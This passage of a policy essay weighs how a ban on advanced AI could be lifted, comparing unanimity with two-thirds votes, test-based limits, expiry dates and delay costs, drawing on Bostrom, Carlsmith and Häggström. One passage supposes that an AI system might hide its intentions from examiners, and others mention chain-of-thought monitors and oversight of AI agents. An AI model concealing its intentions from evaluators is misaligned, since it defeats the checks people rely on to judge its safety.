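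An earlier review found weaker evidence for a similar conclusion. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but objected that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Embedded evaluators can catch such errors, but at Anthropic they cannot stop a training run, and the company can redact what they publish.

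Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed regular public figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would make changes easier to follow. If several companies published them using the same method, and outside evaluators verified them, a regulator could base a limit on them.

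### Which risk, how much, and who sets the line

A regulator setting a limit must first decide which danger to measure. Laboratory tests with novices concern biological weapons, while the speed of AI research matters mainly for loss of control. Neither measure would detect mass surveillance or the loss of a million office jobs. A company could stay below every limit in this section and still build something that many people consider unacceptable. Even more accurate measures would be irrelevant to someone who wants a say over how society uses AI.

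The measurements don't determine where the limit should be either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an informed guess about where surprises may begin. Developers could set the limit well above that range to leave a margin. Negotiators did this in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, whose limits were meant to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. But somebody would still have to decide how many months of warning are enough.

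That choice depends on what people are willing to risk or give up. Experts might put the chance of catastrophe from the next model at 1 in 1,000 and expect a year's delay to halve it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a year's delay might also lead to many deaths. A patient with an incurable cancer and a healthy parent of small children could accept all these estimates and still disagree about waiting.

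The proposals also differ on who should decide. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, while Amodei wants legislation as well. Developers understand their models best, but they also profit from a generous limit and lose the most from one that favors a rival. A legislature can set a limit by majority vote despite disagreement, as the British Parliament did when it enacted the fourteen-day limit on embryo research. Inspectors can check that limit by counting days, but a limit on AI would need evaluators whose evidence the public may never see.

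Pachocki's milestone leaves a smaller version of the same problem. He has not specified how well a successor to chain-of-thought monitors must work or who would certify that it does. If every developer had to agree that the new monitors were good enough, lifting the numerical limit would still require consensus. But that agreement would involve only a handful of companies and a specific technical question, which is far easier to settle than what all of humanity may use AI for.

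## Does a consensus condition amount to indefinite delay?

Critics often call a requirement for worldwide agreement a permanent ban under another name. A narrower condition, such as a few companies agreeing that a new monitoring tool works, might be met within months. The critics may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that nobody can meet the worldwide condition, that nobody will meet it soon enough to matter, or that its supporters never wanted anyone to meet it.

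To show that a condition can never be met, a critic has to identify an obstacle that will remain whatever people do. That obstacle might be a principled objector whom no evidence could move, as in the dispute over research cloning, or a circular requirement. Dean Ball, for example, worries that scientists can judge a superintelligence only by testing it, which the ban forbids. But some groups have met consensus conditions. In mid-1974 American microbiologists stopped their experiments on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, until they could resolve the safety concerns together. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming. They were specialists who wanted to get back to work, though, and they had to agree only on precautions.

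The second claim is about speed, so supporting it requires an estimate of how fast opinion is converging and a judgement about how long is too long. Thirty years might be a reasonable wait for a technology that would mostly save labour, but far too long to wait for a cure.

The third claim is about motives, and the best evidence is what supporters say they would accept. The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, wants developers to wait for consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition. Someone who secretly wanted a permanent ban would be unlikely to propose the easier standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually,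 with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses. They may be sincere, but their plan could still take generations, so knowing supporters' motives does little to predict how long a halt would last.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

The United Nations has 193 member states. If each independently agrees to lift a ban with probability *p*, the chance that all agree is *p*¹⁹³. A two-thirds vote of the whole membership needs 129 states.

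| Chance that each state agrees | All 193 agree | At least 129 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 1 in 20,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 75% | Less than 1 in 10²⁴ | Over 99% |
| 60% | Practically zero | About 3% |

For an even chance of unanimity, each state's probability of agreeing, *p*, would have to be 99.6%. Diplomatic consensus is somewhat easier to reach because a state that doesn't care can stay silent, so *p* becomes the probability that a state does not object.

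Trying again every year would help if governments made a fresh decision each time. If each state had a 99% chance of agreeing in any given year, it would take about seven years on average for all of them to agree in the same year. At 95%, it would take about 20,000 years. But a state that refuses on principle this year will probably refuse next year too, so repeated attempts may achieve very little.

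### States that follow and states that hold out

Governments do not decide independently. If the 193 states formed ten blocs of roughly equal size whose members always decided alike, and each bloc had a 75% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimity would rise from almost zero to 5.6%. The chance of a two-thirds majority would fall from over 99% to 78%. The table therefore overstates both the difficulty of unanimity and the ease of reaching a two-thirds majority, but the gap between them is still wide.

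In a 2026 essay on restraint in AI development, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a reason to expect rivals to copy each other. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing lowers the risk if the rival is racing, but adds 40 percentage points if the rival is waiting. Both countries could therefore settle into a halt or a race, and neither would want to change course alone. Carlsmith warns that this reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because it will race whatever the others do.

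A halt can also end before anyone has met its condition, if one government resumes and others follow. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

A unanimity rule also lets every state demand concessions in return for its consent. If lifting the ban would benefit the other states by 100 and harm the last objector by 1, the objector can hold out for concessions worth nearly 100. If two states each demand 60, the others will refuse because the total exceeds their benefit, and the ban will stay in place even though smaller concessions would have left everyone better off. Under a two-thirds rule, the majority could ignore both demands. Holdouts may also want concessions on another subject, as when governments bundled two kinds of cloning together.

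Rivals would also find it hard to convince each other that a system is safe, because the country that built it would have to show foreign evaluators how it works. Carlsmith expects governments to fear that some evaluators would take these secrets home, where the secrets could speed up a covert project. The leading country might therefore prefer to withhold even good evidence of safety.

### Whether a temporary halt becomes permanent

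In 2023, when campaigners were asking for a six-month pause, some opponents argued that a temporary halt would tend to become permanent. Engineers would keep improving chips and algorithms while nobody trained larger models, creating spare capacity that AI researchers call an overhang. Once the halt ended, developers could use all of it at once, and AI capabilities might jump suddenly. Regulators who foresaw the jump would be afraid to end the halt, and every extension would make the jump larger.

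The overhang could be considerable. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. In four years it would halve six times, making the same chips 64 times as effective. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, though, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Regulators could also release the capacity gradually. If they raised the limit fourfold three times, with a safety test before each increase, developers would have used the whole 64-fold gain without any single large jump. The overhang is therefore a good reason to end a halt gradually, but a weaker reason not to have one.

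The same opponents made a second point that is harder to answer. An AI system might hide its intentions from the people examining it, so nobody can strictly prove that it is safe. If the law required such a proof, a six-month pause could last for decades.

Bostrom describes how a halt could drag on through procrastination. Governments might find every launch date too soon, much as a swimmer who has resolved to swim may still balk at the cold water. The people in charge might be mostly healthy and comfortable, with little reason to hurry. When their chosen date arrived, successors in the same position would have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but he is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Requiring worldwide consensus would give governments collectively that kind of discretion.

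Some past halts were temporary, and others became permanent. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted less than a year. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed the funding in 2017 under a new review procedure. Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to give up nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023.

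The American scientists and officials wanted research to continue and were looking for precautions. In Germany, a large movement had opposed nuclear power for decades, and the accident gave it a majority. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that it matters who supports a halt. If the divided coalition behind the 2025 statement won a temporary ban, some of its members would campaign to keep it after the safety researchers were satisfied.

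A permanent ban would also need enforcement, which gets harder as algorithms improve. Carlsmith calculates that, at the present pace of improvement, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades without surveillance that would itself be frightening. A worldwide halt that waits for consensus may therefore be more likely to collapse than to last forever.

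### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure disease and reverse ageing, so he counts these deaths as a harm of delay. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to playing Russian roulette.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so when *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

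Governments can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk shrinks by a constant fraction each year while people go on dying at a constant rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year saves more expected life through safety than it costs in deaths. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk shrinks. It follows from Bostrom's formula that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

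(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years, which leaves a 19% risk. If the risk halves each year, the best delay is about four years, which leaves a risk of about 3%. Bostrom finds that for most starting values the best delay is a single-digit number of years.

These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year (1/40). Carlsmith considers this too high and uses 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate. Because most people die old, fewer people would die during a short delay than a constant 2.5% implies. With 0.75% in the formula, the nine-year wait becomes about 20 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. People alive today would die at a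 rising rate as they aged, so the best answer probably lies between the two.

Carlsmith also counts the danger of other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which he puts at about 0.1% a year. He concludes that another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether one cares most about civilisation or about the people alive now. He expects researchers to achieve such reductions for some years, though maybe not for decades. He therefore objects to requiring a formal proof or near-total consensus before AI development resumes, because people applying that standard could keep waiting long after an extra year had stopped making anyone safer.

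Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his models. Including them would make extinction count as far worse and usually justify a longer wait. Häggström objects that Bostrom also ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

### The case for a demanding condition

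In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. He argues that AI companies are running a much larger risk without asking the people they endanger.

Small risks also accumulate. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If companies took that as permission to run a 2% risk with every new model, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or 49%. Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before release, because they impose it and nobody could undo the harm.

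This is a strong reason to forbid dangerous systems by default, but it doesn't by itself justify requiring consensus, since a regulator could judge the developers' evidence. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to involve more people, which they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five well-meaning laboratories could each launch a moderately harmful system alone, and each has an independent 16% chance of mistaking it for a beneficial one. The chance that at least one launches it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

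Requiring all five laboratories to agree would reverse the error, as with the hypothetical countries Arden, Belmar and Castra, and the laboratories would block an equally beneficial system 58% of the time. Simple majority voting, one of the remedies that Bostrom and colleagues suggest, would lead to either mistake only about 3% of the time. Requiring four of the five to agree would allow a harmful launch 0.3% of the time and block a beneficial one 18% of the time, which may be worth accepting if the harm could be irreversible. The unilateralist's curse is thus a good argument for deciding together, and even for requiring a large majority, but a poor argument for giving everyone a veto.

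They also discuss who should vote. If only those able to launch the system vote, the result may favour enthusiasts, since more cautious groups may have chosen not to develop the ability. Including everyone the system would affect could correct this. One objection they raise to their own proposal is that much historical progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. They reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right more readily than those who did damage.

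### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

People are far more likely to agree on a principle if they don't also have to agree on the reasons for it. The American philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could support the same principles of justice, and called this an overlapping consensus. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of Catholics, who might accept the principles because of their natural law tradition, and secular humanists, who might accept them for other reasons. Similarly, a Catholic and an atheist could both insist that humans, rather than AI, should make decisions about life and death, although only the Catholic believes in the soul.

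In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1994) doubts that shared principles are enough to settle specific questions. Many Americans believe in racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Legislators can agree that a regulation should provide "a margin of safety" but leave officials who weren't part of the agreement to decide how wide the margin is. UNESCO's members similarly rejected mass surveillance without defining it.

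Sunstein is more interested in what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on a particular case and only a narrow reason for it. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without a theory of criminal punishment. They can support protecting an endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, because they want a stable ecosystem or because the species might one day provide a medicine. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research also attracted support from people with different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) applies Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where people who worry about biased algorithms and people who worry about superintelligence could back the same measures without giving up their separate goals.

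Such an agreement offers little guidance when circumstances change. Someone who accepted the fourteen-day limit because younger embryos feel no pain might agree to extend it by a few days, but someone who accepted it because of twinning would have no reason to. *The Age of Mixed Results*, a New Republic review of one of Sunstein's later books, makes the related complaint that judges owe the public an account of their reasons. AI changes much faster than embryology, so people would have to renegotiate agreements about it more often.

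Still, this kind of agreement is probably the most that a lifting condition can require of 193 governments. Without settling what AI is for, they could agree that developers may build one specified class of model after it passes one specified test, then consider the next class separately. *Incomplete Ideal Theory* (Berg 2019) defends a similar approach to political progress, in which people who disagree about the ideal society can still make improvements over time. This approach also resembles the Quaker practice that Baylis admires.

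### Combining a test, a vote and an expiry date

A consensus condition uses one decision for several purposes, which a treaty could separate. Evaluators would test whether the next class of models was safe enough. If it passed, members could raise the limit by one step with a two-thirds vote. The arrangement would expire after five years unless members renewed it. The test would track the danger, and Finke ranks tracking the danger first among the qualities of a good condition. The vote would give governments a say without giving each of them a veto, and the expiry date would force them to reconsider the arrangement.

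Bostrom's work gives this design some support. In one of his models, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous a system is and learns more from repeated tests. The best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly, which a fixed date doesn't allow. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Carlsmith likewise prefers reapplying standards at each new level of capability over one long pause. He suggests sunset clauses to keep an international regulator from entrenching itself.

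The number of votes needed to renew the limit matters as much as its expiry date. If 60% of members want to keep the limit, they can renew it under a simple majority rule, but under a two-thirds rule it expires, even if every model has failed its tests. Drafters could tie the threshold to the test results, so that renewal needs the support of a third of members after a failed test and two-thirds after a successful one.

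Alternatively, the time limit could apply to the veto rather than the ban. Governments would seek consensus for two years, then decide by a two-thirds vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, with a delay of 24 hours. An objector would have time to ask for more tests or better terms, but could not block a decision indefinitely. The ban would stay in place unless governments voted to lift it, so a dangerous technology would not become legal merely because a date had passed.

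The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty under which other countries could outvote them on a matter of survival. Drafters could require the two-thirds majority to include both. That would give each a veto, but two vetoes are still far better than 193. If each had a 75% chance of agreeing, independently of the other, there would be a 56% chance that both agreed.
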